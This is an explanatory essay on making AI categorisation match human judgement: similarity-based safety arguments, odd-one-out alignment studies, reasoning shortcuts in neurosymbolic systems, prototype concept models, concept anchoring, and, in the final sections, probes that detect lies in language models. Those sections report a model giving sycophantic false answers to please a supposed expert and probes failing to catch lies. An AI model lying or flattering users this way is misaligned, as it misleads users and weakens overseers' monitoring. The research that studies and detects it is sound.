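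Psychologists usually estimate the weights from people's answers, and often the positions as well. They ask people how similar the items in a set are, then use multidimensional scaling to find the positions that best reproduce the answers. Goldstone and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain how a person or a program working alone would arrive at those positions. An AI system has to place pictures that nobody has rated, so it takes their positions from a neural network. The network's representation may have hundreds of dimensions, and training gives some of them more influence than others without anyone deciding how much each should have.

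### The argument from validated cases

Salay and Czarnecki (2022), in *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, propose using similarity to support a safety case for self-driving cars. Society accepts that a mature, unimpaired person perceives well enough to drive, so Salay and Czarnecki look for evidence that a car's classifier does at least as well. Average accuracy is weak evidence because a classifier can match people's average and still fail on pictures that people find easy.

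Salay and Czarnecki start from the theory that people recognise things by comparing them with prototypes or remembered examples. If engineers build a classifier that works the same way, and experts confirm that its stored cases are good ones, there is reason to expect it to extend the category to new cases as people would. Salay and Czarnecki call this "evidence from alignment". Its main condition, which they state themselves, is that the classifier must also judge similarity as people do. In the mushroom example, an expert could confirm that both reference mushrooms are correctly labelled and still not know whether the program will call the next one edible.

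The proposed design would ideally use one general component for judging similarity, which engineers could train, test thoroughly and reuse in many classifiers. The evidence that this is possible is mixed. Similarity alone can also mislead. A person walking a bicycle looks like a cyclist but is a pedestrian, because being a cyclist depends on riding. The design therefore adds a slower reasoning step that can overrule the comparison when there is time.

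### Whether people use stored cases

A classifier that compares new cases with stored ones may disagree with people, even with a perfect similarity function, if people do not classify that way. The laboratory comparisons that favoured exemplar models over prototype models mostly used simple artificial items. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths compared the models on small photographs from ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks, in *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale* (2019). They collected 511,400 judgements of 10,000 images, about 51 per image. People chose the official label 95 percent of the time on average, but only 9 percent of the time for one image.

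The researchers then fitted prototype and exemplar models to these choices, using four kinds of representation. Both kinds of model predicted people's choices well with representations from two networks trained to classify such images, but not with hand-designed features or representations from a network trained without labels. With the two classification networks' representations, prototype models predicted the choices better than exemplar models, the reverse of the usual laboratory result.

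This is weaker evidence about people than it seems, because both networks had already learned to separate these same ten categories. Such training tends to pull each category into one compact cluster, which an average summarizes well, so the prototype models may have won because of how the networks represented the pictures. The failure of the other two representations is more useful here, since it shows that a good decision rule cannot make up for a poor representation.

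Glass and Kurtz (2024), in *Do People Know More Than Exemplar Models Would Predict?*, present their work as a new challenge to exemplar models, using the kind of artificial items that usually suit those models. People learned two categories whose members form an inner and an outer circle when plotted by their features. Comparing averages cannot separate the categories, because both circles have the same centre. Glass and Kurtz matched the test items for similarity to the studied ones, to distinguish people who had grasped the overall pattern from people who were comparing single items. Their report is a one-page conference abstract without figures, so it is weak evidence. If they are right, an exemplar classifier will fail to match people's judgments when they extend a category along a pattern into regions where they have no stored case, as they sometimes will.

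### Comparing networks with people's similarity judgements

The *odd-one-out task* is the main test of whether a network judges similarity as people do. People see three pictures and choose the one that differs most from the other two. Given a cat, a dog and a candelabra, nearly everyone chooses the candelabra. The choice is harder with a knife, a table and a candelabra. To get a network's answer, a program compares the network's representations of the three pictures, finds the closest pair and names the remaining picture. Random guessing would agree with people a third of the time.

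*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022), an early large comparison, used 1.46 million answers about triplets of pictures showing 1,854 kinds of object. People disagree on many triplets, so even a perfect predictor could agree with them only about 67 percent of the time. How well a network classified ImageNet pictures was almost unrelated to how well it matched people's choices (a correlation of 0.099). Network size and architecture also had little effect on the match, while the training data and objective mattered much more. Food and animals were easier to recover from the networks' representations than sports and royalty.

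The study also found that much of the mismatch was easy to reduce. The researchers used people's answers to learn a matrix $W$, and replaced each representation $x$ with $Wx$. Like the weights on shape and colour, $W$ changes how much each dimension counts, but it can also mix dimensions. This substantially raised the networks' agreement with people, both on pictures of objects that the researchers had held back and on two other sets of human judgements. The networks' representations evidently contained much of the information people rely on, but with the wrong weights.

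Language models show a similar pattern. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 models questions such as which of two named objects is more similar to a third. Models trained to follow instructions matched people better than models without that training, while the number of parameters had a limited effect. The largest model had 42 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's biggest systems. The researchers repeated the analysis with 213 emotion words, which are closer to the abstract categories that matter most for alignment but still far from "harm".

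### Training on similarity judgements

A matrix applied at the end can only stretch and mix what a network already records. Changing the network itself takes far more data, and the human judgements cover only a few thousand pictures. Networks trained on them directly fit those pictures too closely and lose earlier skills. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which *Nature* published in 2025, found a way around this shortage in three steps:

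1. The researchers took a strong image network, left its weights alone and trained a small added layer on the human odd-one-out answers. They call the result the teacher.
2. They sorted about a million ImageNet pictures into clusters using the teacher's representations, drew triplets from the clusters and had the teacher judge them. This produced millions of imitation human answers, a dataset called AligNet.
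3. They trained other networks, the students, to reproduce the teacher's answers, including how uncertain the teacher was about each triplet.

*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives an example of the errors the method is meant to remove. Most people shown a fox, a starfish and a cat pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most image networks pick the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture. In one network, the representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruit before the training and close to those of other animals after it.

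The researchers tested the students on new judgements from people. For triplets from broadly different categories, the original networks agreed with the majority answer 36 to 57 percent of the time, the worst barely beating chance. After training, agreement rose to 66 to 69 percent. This is higher than the 62 percent agreement among people because the students were scored against the majority answer, and individuals often disagree with the majority. Gains were smaller for fine distinctions within a category, where most networks started between 46 and 58 percent and all ended between 59 and 63. For the broad triplets, training also raised the correlation between the networks' uncertainty and how long people took to answer, from less than 0.2 to about 0.5.

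Classification from very few reference cases also improved. With one labelled picture per category, the student networks beat the original networks in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten datasets. One network became 2.7 times as accurate at telling pet breeds apart.

This is the best evidence that engineers can make a similarity function more human-like, and that doing so helps with new categories. But nearly all the training answers came from the teacher, so wherever it predicts people's answers wrongly, the students learn the same error. Eight comparisons showed no improvement, so the benefit is not guaranteed for any given category. The evidence is also limited to photographs of objects and scenes, for which people's judgements are relatively easy to collect.

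### Similarity depends on the question

Even a network that matched people's average judgements perfectly would have only one fixed set of similarities, while people's judgements change with context. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that no single distance could capture them for this reason. Nosofsky responded in 1986 by keeping the distances and letting the weight on each dimension change with context.

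Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, apply this idea to current image networks. Consider pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. A fixed similarity function groups the canoe with the cart, since both are vehicles, and makes the dog the odd one out. When the context is a picture of a deer, people group the dog with the horse and leave out the canoe. The researchers' program computes the similarity of pictures $i$ and $j$ in context $c$ as

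$$s_{ij\mid c} = \tilde{x}_i^{\top} A_c\, \tilde{x}_j$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{x}_j$ are adjusted representations of the two pictures. A small network produces the matrix $A_c$ from the context picture, so each context brings its own weights. This improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15 percent over a version without context. It also helped networks that had already gone through the AligNet training, so that training had not removed the problem.

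The human data came from a slightly different task. People saw one picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. The researchers then built triplets from the two chosen pictures and one that the person had passed over. When the central picture was a deer, people were therefore choosing the pictures most like a deer, rather than picking the odd one out of three in the context of a deer. The experiment shows that similarity depends on what people are asked to compare things with, which is a narrower finding than a general effect of context.

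Even this narrower result is a problem for the safety argument. An expert approves a set of reference cases with some purpose in mind, and the same cases may need different weights for another purpose. A self-driving car might need to group a horse and cart with animals, which can bolt, when deciding whether to brake, but with slow vehicles when planning to overtake. A picture supplied the context in the experiment, but somebody has to decide what the context is in a deployed system.

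### How much human-like similarity helps

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, asked whether networks that judge similarity as people do also learn better from few examples. In their mathematical model, a teacher tells a student where a new object belongs by answering questions such as "is it closer to this object or to that one?" The student has its own representation, in which a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers would be the other way round. The teacher's answers therefore act like a noisy message, and each carries only

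$$C(\varepsilon) = 1 + \varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits of useful information. The number of answers that the student needs grows in proportion to $1/C$. With full agreement, $C$ is 1. If a tenth of the answers are reversed, the student needs almost twice as many, and if three tenths are reversed, more than eight times as many. At one half, the answers are worthless. Above one half they become useful again, because a student that knows most answers are reversed can turn them round. The model therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, with the best learning at very high and very low agreement.

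They compared 491 image networks with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people and found such a curve. The table shows the curve on two harder tests. It uses one of their three measures of human likeness and averages over five networks in each group.

| Networks | Correct on photographs that usually fool networks | Correct on black-and-white sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Five most human-like | 60% | 48% |
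| Five nearest the average | 10% | 27% |
| Five least human-like | 31% | 38% |

The model explains the high end of the curve better than the low end. A network that had nothing in common with people would agree with them on about half of such questions, which is the worst point in the model. A network would benefit from low agreement only if it were systematically opposite to people, which seems unlikely for ordinary image networks. A simpler explanation is that some strong networks organise pictures in their own way. For example, every network in the BEiT family scored very low on human likeness and high on learning from few examples.

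The practical finding, which does not depend on the model, is that networks with more human-like similarity tend to learn well, though other kinds of similarity can work well too. This relation explained about 20 percent of the differences between networks in learning from one example per category. It was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits. Because it is only a correlation, the AligNet experiments are better evidence of cause, since they compare the same networks before and after training.

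### Matching people as they learn a category

The safety argument needs an AI system to learn categories as people do, and a system can learn a category well without doing so. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, tested this more directly. In one experiment, 91 people decided which of two cartoon dinosaurs would like each of 120 pictured gifts, and learned after each choice whether they had been right. The hidden rule depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the picture was. No picture appeared twice, so people had to generalise every time. In a second experiment, 82 people learned which pictures earned the most points.

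For each of 86 networks, the researchers trained a simple model on the pictures and answers shown so far, and used it to predict people's next choice. All but one of the networks predicted these choices better than chance. The best were versions of CLIP, a kind of network that learns from pictures paired with text. The researchers also tested networks that others had adjusted by three methods to be more human-like. None consistently improved the match with people's choices, and one, DreamSim, made it worse. Another, gLocal, had been trained on the same similarity judgements from which the researchers derived the hidden rules, which should have given it an advantage, but it improved the match for only some networks.

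The study did not include AligNet, which came later and may do better because it changes networks more thoroughly. Until someone tests AligNet this way, a good score on similarity judgements is not enough to show that a network will extend a category from its reference cases as people would.

Children and networks can differ even when they learn from the same labelled cases. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) showed 24 children aged five to seven pairs of invented objects, some with a label such as "modi", and then asked which new objects were modis. They also trained an image network on the same pairs. When a category depended on shape and only one of six pairs had a label, the children got every answer right in the easier version of the task, while the network got 53 percent, little better than guessing. When the category depended on size,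 the children got 69 percent and the network got 91 percent. In a harder version of the size task, with all six pairs labelled, the children got 48 percent and the network got every answer right.

These results look like the mushroom example with real learners. The children gave more weight to shape, as children usually do when learning names for objects, and the network gave more weight to size. The comparison was not quite equal, because the network was told whether the two objects in each unlabelled pair belonged together, and the children were not. That information could have helped the network with size, but it cannot explain why the network did worse on shape.

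## Building reference cases into a network during training

The AligNet researchers used training to change how networks judge similarity in general. Engineers can also use training to tie particular categories inside a network, which researchers call *concepts*, to labelled examples. A driving system, for instance, might first detect whether the camera shows a pedestrian or a red light, then use those concepts to decide whether to stop.

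Concept labels are expensive, and most training data has labels only for the final answer. A frame from a dashboard camera may be labeled to show that the driver stopped, but not why. A network trained only to give the right answers often does not learn the right concepts.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

A *neurosymbolic* system combines a neural network with explicit rules. For example, such a system might look at two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and report whether they differ, an operation called *exclusive-or*. The network reads each digit, and a fixed rule compares the two readings. The only training labels are "same" and "different".

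| Digits in the pictures | Correct reading | Answer | Swapped reading | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0 | Same | 1, 1 | Same |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 1 | Different | 1, 0 | Different |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 0 | Different | 0, 1 | Different |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1 | Same | 0, 0 | Same |

A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gives the right answer every time, so training has no error to correct, however many pictures there are. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which all 20 training runs learned to answer correctly, but 11 had swapped the digits.

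This is a *reasoning shortcut*, which Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, define as accurate answers that obey the rules but rest on wrongly learned concepts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. Swapping 0 and 1 in the inputs to exclusive-or doesn't change the output, so a network that confuses the two digits in this way still gets every answer right. If the rule were addition, the same network would read two 0s as two 1s and answer 2, and training would correct it.

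The rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" has the same kind of symmetry. A network can classify pedestrians as red lights and still stop at the right times. The error becomes dangerous when somebody reuses the concepts with a different rule. Marconato and colleagues imagine the same network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, which would drive on with pedestrians in the road.

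For small systems, it is possible to count the shortcuts. Let $g$ be a true combination of concepts, $\alpha(g)$ the combination that the network reports, and $\beta$ the fixed rule. If the network always reads the same combination in the same way, the number of shortcuts is

$$\#\{\alpha : \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\} - 1$$

The 1 stands for the correct reading. When one network reads each digit separately, it can read the two digits in four ways: correctly, swapped, always as 0 or always as 1. Only the first two give the right answers for all four pairs, so the swapped reading is the only shortcut. A single picture of a 0 labeled "0" rules it out. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) points out that a label for either digit would be enough.

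One label is enough only because the network reads the digits separately. If it processed both pictures together, it could read a digit differently depending on its neighbour. Each of the four pairs would then have two readings that give the right answer, so there would be $2^4 = 16$ ways to read them all, 15 of them shortcuts. Labelling the digits in one kind of pair would still leave seven shortcuts, and removing them all would require labels for all four kinds. The driving dataset BDD-OIA has 21 yes-or-no concepts, which give more than two million combinations.

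A wider range of final answers can sometimes replace concept labels. Suppose a system learns to add digits from just two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out every wrong reading, because the first fixes the value of 5 and the other digits follow from it. Marconato and colleagues also claim that labelling the original two pairs with their products as well as their sums would leave only the correct reading. Although they were looking for rival readings, they missed one, since exchanging 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 changes neither the sums nor the products.

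### One labelled picture per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use prototypes to prevent shortcuts with very few concept labels. Their method works as follows:

1. People label at least one picture for each concept.
2. The program makes a prototype from each concept's labelled pictures and uses the nearest-prototype rule to give every other picture a probability for each concept.
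3. The fixed rule derives a final answer from these probabilities, and training adjusts the network to reduce the error. The program then recomputes the prototypes and repeats the process.

To swap the digits under this method, a network would have to place ordinary 0s close to the labelled 1 and far from the labelled 0. That is hard to learn, because networks tend to give similar pictures similar representations. It is still possible, because a network could place the single labelled 0 apart from all the other 0s and fit every label.

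Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one labelled picture per concept can rule out as many shortcuts as labelling every picture, but their proof avoids this problem by assuming that all pictures of a concept lie closest to the same prototype. Under that assumption, the network has already grouped the pictures correctly, and the labels are needed only to name the groups.

They tested the method on two artificial tasks with one labelled picture per concept. In the first, a system adds handwritten digits but is given only some of the possible pairs. For example, it can get the right sums by misreading 0 and 6 as two 3s, and 2 and 8 as two 5s. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) describes systems that handled this kind of task using only three of the ten digits. The second task involves patterns of coloured shapes. The table gives the lowest and highest share of correctly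 identified concepts among three neurosymbolic systems.

| Training | Digits | Coloured shapes |
|---|---|---|
| No concept labels | 8–13% | 35–39% |
| Ordinary network, first trained on the labelled pictures and more than 150 altered copies | 51–64% | 90–92% |
| Prototypes made from the labelled pictures | 95–98% | 91–94% |

The prototypes made a large difference on the digits. On the shapes, an ordinary network given the same labelled pictures did almost as well, so most of the benefit there came from having labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia attribute this to the shapes being very uniform. One red triangle looks much like another, while people write a 4 in many ways.

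The method also needs a labelled picture of nearly every concept. When a concept has none, the program places that concept's prototype at random among the others. On the shapes, one system's F1 score was 94 percent with all concepts labelled, 65 percent with one unlabelled, 42 percent with two unlabelled, and 25 percent without any labels. The F1 score combines the share of the system's reports that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

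The researchers labelled 126 frames of real driving scenes from BDD-OIA with all 21 concepts. The F1 score rose only from 8 to 16 percent, and it varied so much between runs that the gain may be due to chance. However, the network merged far fewer concepts. Marconato and colleagues list both prototypes and ordinary concept labels as failing to prevent shortcuts on this task. They also warn that the method requires concepts to form clusters in the network's representations. Images of a handwritten 7 probably form a cluster, but there is much less reason to expect that of examples of "harm".

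### What a concept's name leaves open

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed the *concept bottleneck model* in 2020. The network first predicts named concepts, such as "blue eyes" and "triangular ears", and then predicts the answer, such as "husky", from those concepts alone. Training normally uses labels for both the concepts and the answers. A user can see which concepts led to an answer and correct a wrong concept, which may change the answer.

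Without concept labels, such a model can take even more shortcuts than the exclusive-or system, because it also learns the second step. If it has to add two digits that are each 0 or 1, it can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, add those readings and subtract the result from 2, which always gives the right sum. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a model of this kind must find the right concepts. In the paper's experiments, existing methods often failed to meet those conditions, even with several remedies combined.

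Concept labels prevent a wholesale swap, but they constrain only the network's concept scores, not the evidence it uses to compute them. A concept named "has stripes" may respond to a background that usually appears with stripes in the training pictures, just as the wolf classifier responded to snow. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* that users of an ordinary bottleneck model cannot check for this, because they see a concept's name and score but not the visual evidence behind them.

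### Comparing parts of a picture

A *part-prototype network* shows some of that evidence. *This Looks Like That* (Chen et al., 2018) introduced the best-known example, ProtoPNet. For each category, such as a kind of bird, ProtoPNet learns prototypes of typical parts and looks for similar patches in a new picture. The best matches add to that category's score. To explain an answer, the program can show a patch of the new picture next to the training patch it matched.

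The researchers looked up the patches closest to three of the prototypes. The patches showed the heads of black-footed albatrosses for one prototype, the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers for another, and the feet of a gull for the third. They report that a prototype's closest patches generally show the same thing. The network was somewhat less accurate than the best ordinary networks.

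However, ProtoPNet compares representations, and two patches with similar representations need not look alike to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, misled the network with specially crafted noise and with the faint distortions that JPEG compression leaves in images. The JPEG distortions are more worrying in practice, because JPEG files are so widely used and the problem can arise without an attacker. Even when the matched patches look alike, the user cannot tell whether the network matched their colour, their texture or something else. The prototypes also have no names, because nobody labels the parts. A prototype can stand for any visual pattern that helps to identify a bird, whether or not people have a concept for it.

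### Prototypes with named concepts

Colamonaco and colleagues combine the two designs in their *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models*. These models have the named concepts of a bottleneck model, and each concept also has pictures that show what the model counts as evidence for it. A trained model processes a picture in four steps:

1. A segmentation program cuts the picture into parts. For a face, these are the skin, hair, lips and nose.
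2. A network called the *encoder* turns each part into a representation. The *prototype selector* compares this with the representation of every prototype and gives each prototype a probability.
3. The program looks up the prototypes in the *concept table*. Each row holds one prototype's picture and its probability for every concept. The program averages the rows, weighted by the selector's probabilities.
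4. It rounds each concept to yes or no, and a final predictor works out the answer from the concepts of all the parts.

In an example from the slides by Colamonaco and colleagues, one row of the table has 0.9 for "almond eyes" and 0.2 for "triangular ear", and another has 0.0 and 0.8. If the selector gives part of a picture a 70 percent match with the first row and 30 percent with the second, the probability of "almond eyes" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.0 = 0.63, which rounds to yes. The probability of "triangular ear" is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, which rounds to no.

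Training maximises a sum of four terms:

$$\log P(y\mid c_1,\dots,c_n) + \sum_{i}\sum_{j} q_{ij}\,\Big(\log P(c_i\mid j) + \log P(x_i\mid j) - \log(m\,q_{ij})\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the picture's $n$ parts, $c_i$ its concepts, $q_{ij}$ the probability the selector gives prototype $j$ for that part, $m$ the number of prototypes and $y$ the final answer. The first term rewards right answers, and the second rewards choosing prototypes whose rows list the right concepts. The third rewards choosing prototypes that look like the part, since it falls as the squared difference between their pixels grows. The last term penalises the selector for unequal probabilities, to stop it settling on a few prototypes too early.

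The program draws each prototype as a picture, runs the picture through the encoder and uses the result instead of the prototype's stored numbers, so a prototype cannot carry information that its picture lacks. Halfway through training, the program also replaces each prototype's picture with the most similar real image part from the training set. These pictures stay fixed while the rest of the network continues to train.

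The table compares the model with an ordinary concept bottleneck model. The concept scores measure balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cases where a concept is present and cases where it is absent.

| Dataset | Concepts, ordinary bottleneck | Concepts, with prototypes | Answers, ordinary bottleneck | Answers, with prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 81.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
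| ColorMNIST+ (coloured digits) | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| CUB (birds) | 89.9% | 90.0% | 63.6% | 63.4% |

The prototypes lowered concept accuracy by almost three points on faces and by almost nothing elsewhere. But the bird result provides little evidence about readable image parts, because the researchers treated each bird picture as a single part and trained the models on another network's representations of the pictures.

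Readability also depends on the length of the table, which had 30 prototypes for the digits, 120 for the faces and 350 for the birds. On another dataset, of simple objects, adding prototypes improved accuracy, but more prototypes also give people more rows to check.

### Checking and repairing the table

A person who finds a wrong row in the table can correct its concepts, delete it, or add a new prototype with a picture they choose. To test the first two, Colamonaco and colleagues relabelled 30 percent of the 3s in ColorMNIST+ as 1s and 30 percent of the 4s as 8s. Some of the learned prototypes then had the wrong digit in their rows. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures from 92.9 to 96.9 percent. In a separate comparison, correcting their rows raised it from 92.8 to 97.8 percent. The model had reached 99.2 percent when trained on clean labels.

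This kind of repair is useful because a person can fix many predictions by changing one row, without relabelling the training data. But the test was easy, since anyone can see that a picture of a 3 should not be labelled "1". In CelebA, the concepts include "pointy nose" and the final answers include "attractive", and two people checking those rows could well disagree.

In this experiment, the program picked the prototypes, rather than people selecting reference cases in advance. People supplied concept labels for the training pictures and inspected the result. Adding a prototype by hand would come closer to anchoring a concept to a curated set, but the repair experiments covered only removal and correction.

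The table also does not specify how the encoder measures similarity. Colamonaco and colleagues define a concept such as "red" as "looks like this picture or looks like that one", and the encoder determines what "looks like" means. The encoder keeps changing after the program has fixed the prototype pictures. Approving every row therefore does not meet the main condition in Salay and Czarnecki's safety argument.

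Cutting pictures into parts rules out some errors, because the program blacks out everything outside a part before the part goes to the encoder. If the segmentation program cuts out the wolf cleanly, the snow around it cannot affect the wolf's concepts. Snow on its fur still could, and there is no protection when the whole picture counts as one part, as in the bird experiment.

### Reserving a place for a concept

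In these models, training determines where the network represents each concept. With *Sparse Concept Anchoring*, engineers choose the location before training starts. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested this on *autoencoders*, networks that turn an input into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct the input from the list. The inputs were colours, described by their amounts of red, green and blue, and each list had four or five numbers. The program scaled each list, treated as a vector, to length 1, so that only its direction mattered. The researchers reserved the direction $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ for red.

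Training minimises the reconstruction error plus several other terms. For a scaled representation $\hat z$ and a reserved direction $\hat v$, the main ones are

$$\text{attraction: } 1 - \hat z\cdot\hat v \qquad\quad \text{repulsion: } \max(0,\ \hat z\cdot\hat v)$$

The attraction term applies only to examples labelled "red". It is zero when the representation points exactly in the reserved direction and grows as the angle between them increases. The optional repulsion term applies to every example, labelled or not. It moves representations away from the reserved direction early in training, before the attraction term pulls the labelled reds towards it. A separate term spreads the colours out by raising the similarity between each pair of examples to the power of 100. A similarity of 0.99 then counts as 0.37 and one of 0.9 as 0.00003, so only near-duplicates push each other apart.

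Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples (0.09 percent) were labeled "red", and the labels were noisy. In each experiment, the researchers trained 60 autoencoders, and red ended up in the intended place in all of them.

Because engineers know where red is, they can remove it without first searching for it. Fraser and Wielopolski tried two ways. *Suppression* leaves the weights alone and subtracts the red component from a representation while the network is running:

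$$\hat z' = \hat z - (\hat z\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

For pure red, the subtraction leaves nothing. If the network then outputs middle grey by default, the average squared error over the three colour channels should be 0.25. The measured error was 0.28. *Weight ablation* permanently zeroes all the weights into or out of the reserved dimension. The table shows how much each method increased the error, with and without repulsion during training.

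| Colour | Suppression, attraction only | Ablation, attraction only | Suppression, with repulsion | Ablation, with repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | +0.28 | +0.33 | +0.21 | +0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | +0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey and white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without repulsion, deleting red also destroyed cyan, its opposite. Attraction had brought the labelled reds to the reserved dimension, but nothing stopped the network from using the same dimension for other colours. Positive reference cases alone are not enough, because they can show that red is in a certain place without showing that only red is there.

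The researchers took the table's figures from the most selective of the strongest runs in each experiment. Suppression was consistently selective across all 60 runs, but ablation varied much more. An engineer who trained only one model might get worse results than those in the table.

Choosing the direction also doesn't determine which colours count as red. The labels pull a few examples towards it, and the network places the other colours where that helps it reconstruct them. Suppressing the direction caused errors that grew roughly as the square of a colour's similarity to red, so the category had no sharp edge. That may suit a colour, but a rule for blocking messages needs a boundary, which somebody would have to set separately.

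Colour is also an unusually easy test, because the amount of red is one of the three input numbers and people can label it with little doubt. Fraser and Wielopolski expect language to be harder, because similarity there depends on context and labels are more subjective, and a larger share of examples may need labels. They suggest testing language models about the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, before moving to more abstract concepts. Language models also have connections that let information bypass individual layers, which might allow a model to keep using a concept outside the place engineers reserved for it.

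## Finding a category inside a trained model from labelled examples

Developers train most large language models without assigning any concept a specific place inside the model. After training, people can still fit a probe by running reference cases through the model and looking for a pattern in its internal activity that separates the positive cases from the negative ones.

Much of the research on probes concerns truth and deception. People seldom disagree about whether a simple statement is true, so unclear labels are rarely the reason a probe fails on new statements.

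### Fitting and scoring a probe

A language model splits text into pieces called *tokens* and processes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has a representation of every token, which in Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, consists of 8,192 numbers. A researcher builds a truth probe in three steps:

1. Run each labelled statement through the model and record the numbers at one chosen layer, usually averaged over the tokens. This gives one representation $h$ per statement.
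2. Use the labels to find a direction $w$ that separates true statements from false ones.
3. Score a new statement by how far its representation extends in that direction, which is $w\cdot h$.

The simplest direction is the difference between the two class averages, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) calls a mass-mean probe:

$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

With a threshold halfway between the averages, this is the nearest-prototype rule again. The other common method is *logistic regression*, which gives each statement a probability of being true:

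$$P(\text{true}\mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The fitting program adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the given labels as probable as possible. It usually also applies *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights.

Researchers often report a probe's success as its *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in seven of the nine true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. If the labels were swapped, it would be 2/9, or 0.22. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and an AUROC far below that means the probe separates the cases well but ranks them in reverse order.

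AUROC measures only the ranking, so a probe can score well and still be useless at a particular threshold. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe that reached an AUROC of 0.936 on a set of lies by Llama-3.3-70B. At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of ordinary answers, it caught none of the 139 lies. They used a common definition of lying for language models, under which a model lies when it asserts something that contradicts what it consistently answers when nothing pushes it to lie.

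### Several kinds of truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) tests whether a probe fitted on one kind of truth works on others. The five kinds were definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), facts about the world, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. Each kind except ethics had about 600 true and 600 false statements, written by a language model and filtered by hand. The researchers presented most of the statements as Llama-3.3-70B's reply to the request "Please tell me a fact."

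Each probe scored above 0.95 on new statements of its own kind, and the probes also worked well on the other kinds. For example, a probe fitted on definitions scored 0.99 on facts about the world.

The researchers then tested two kinds of lying. For *sycophantic lying*, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. The model switched to the expert's answer 8.5 percent of the time, and the researchers counted these switches as lies. For *expectation-inverted lying*, the user asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Making false statements then meant doing what the user asked, so the researchers counted true statements as lies.

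Probes fitted on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on these tests. Conversely, a probe fitted on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements.

The labels in the expectation-inverted set call true statements lies, so a probe that tracked plain truth should score near 0 there, and one that tracked compliance with the user's request should score near 1. A score of about 0.55 fits neither, so the probes had probably learned some mixture of the two. Truth and compliance coincide whenever a user asks for a fact. The statements about definitions, the world, logic and fiction all answered such requests, so they don't separate the two properties, even though they differ in subject. It is also debatable whether a true statement from a character who is supposed to be dishonest is a lie, and the researchers settled that question through their choice of labels.

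A single probe fitted on all the kinds of truth and lying did well on each of them. The model's activity therefore contained a direction that worked for all of them, but the narrower sets of examples had not been enough to find it.

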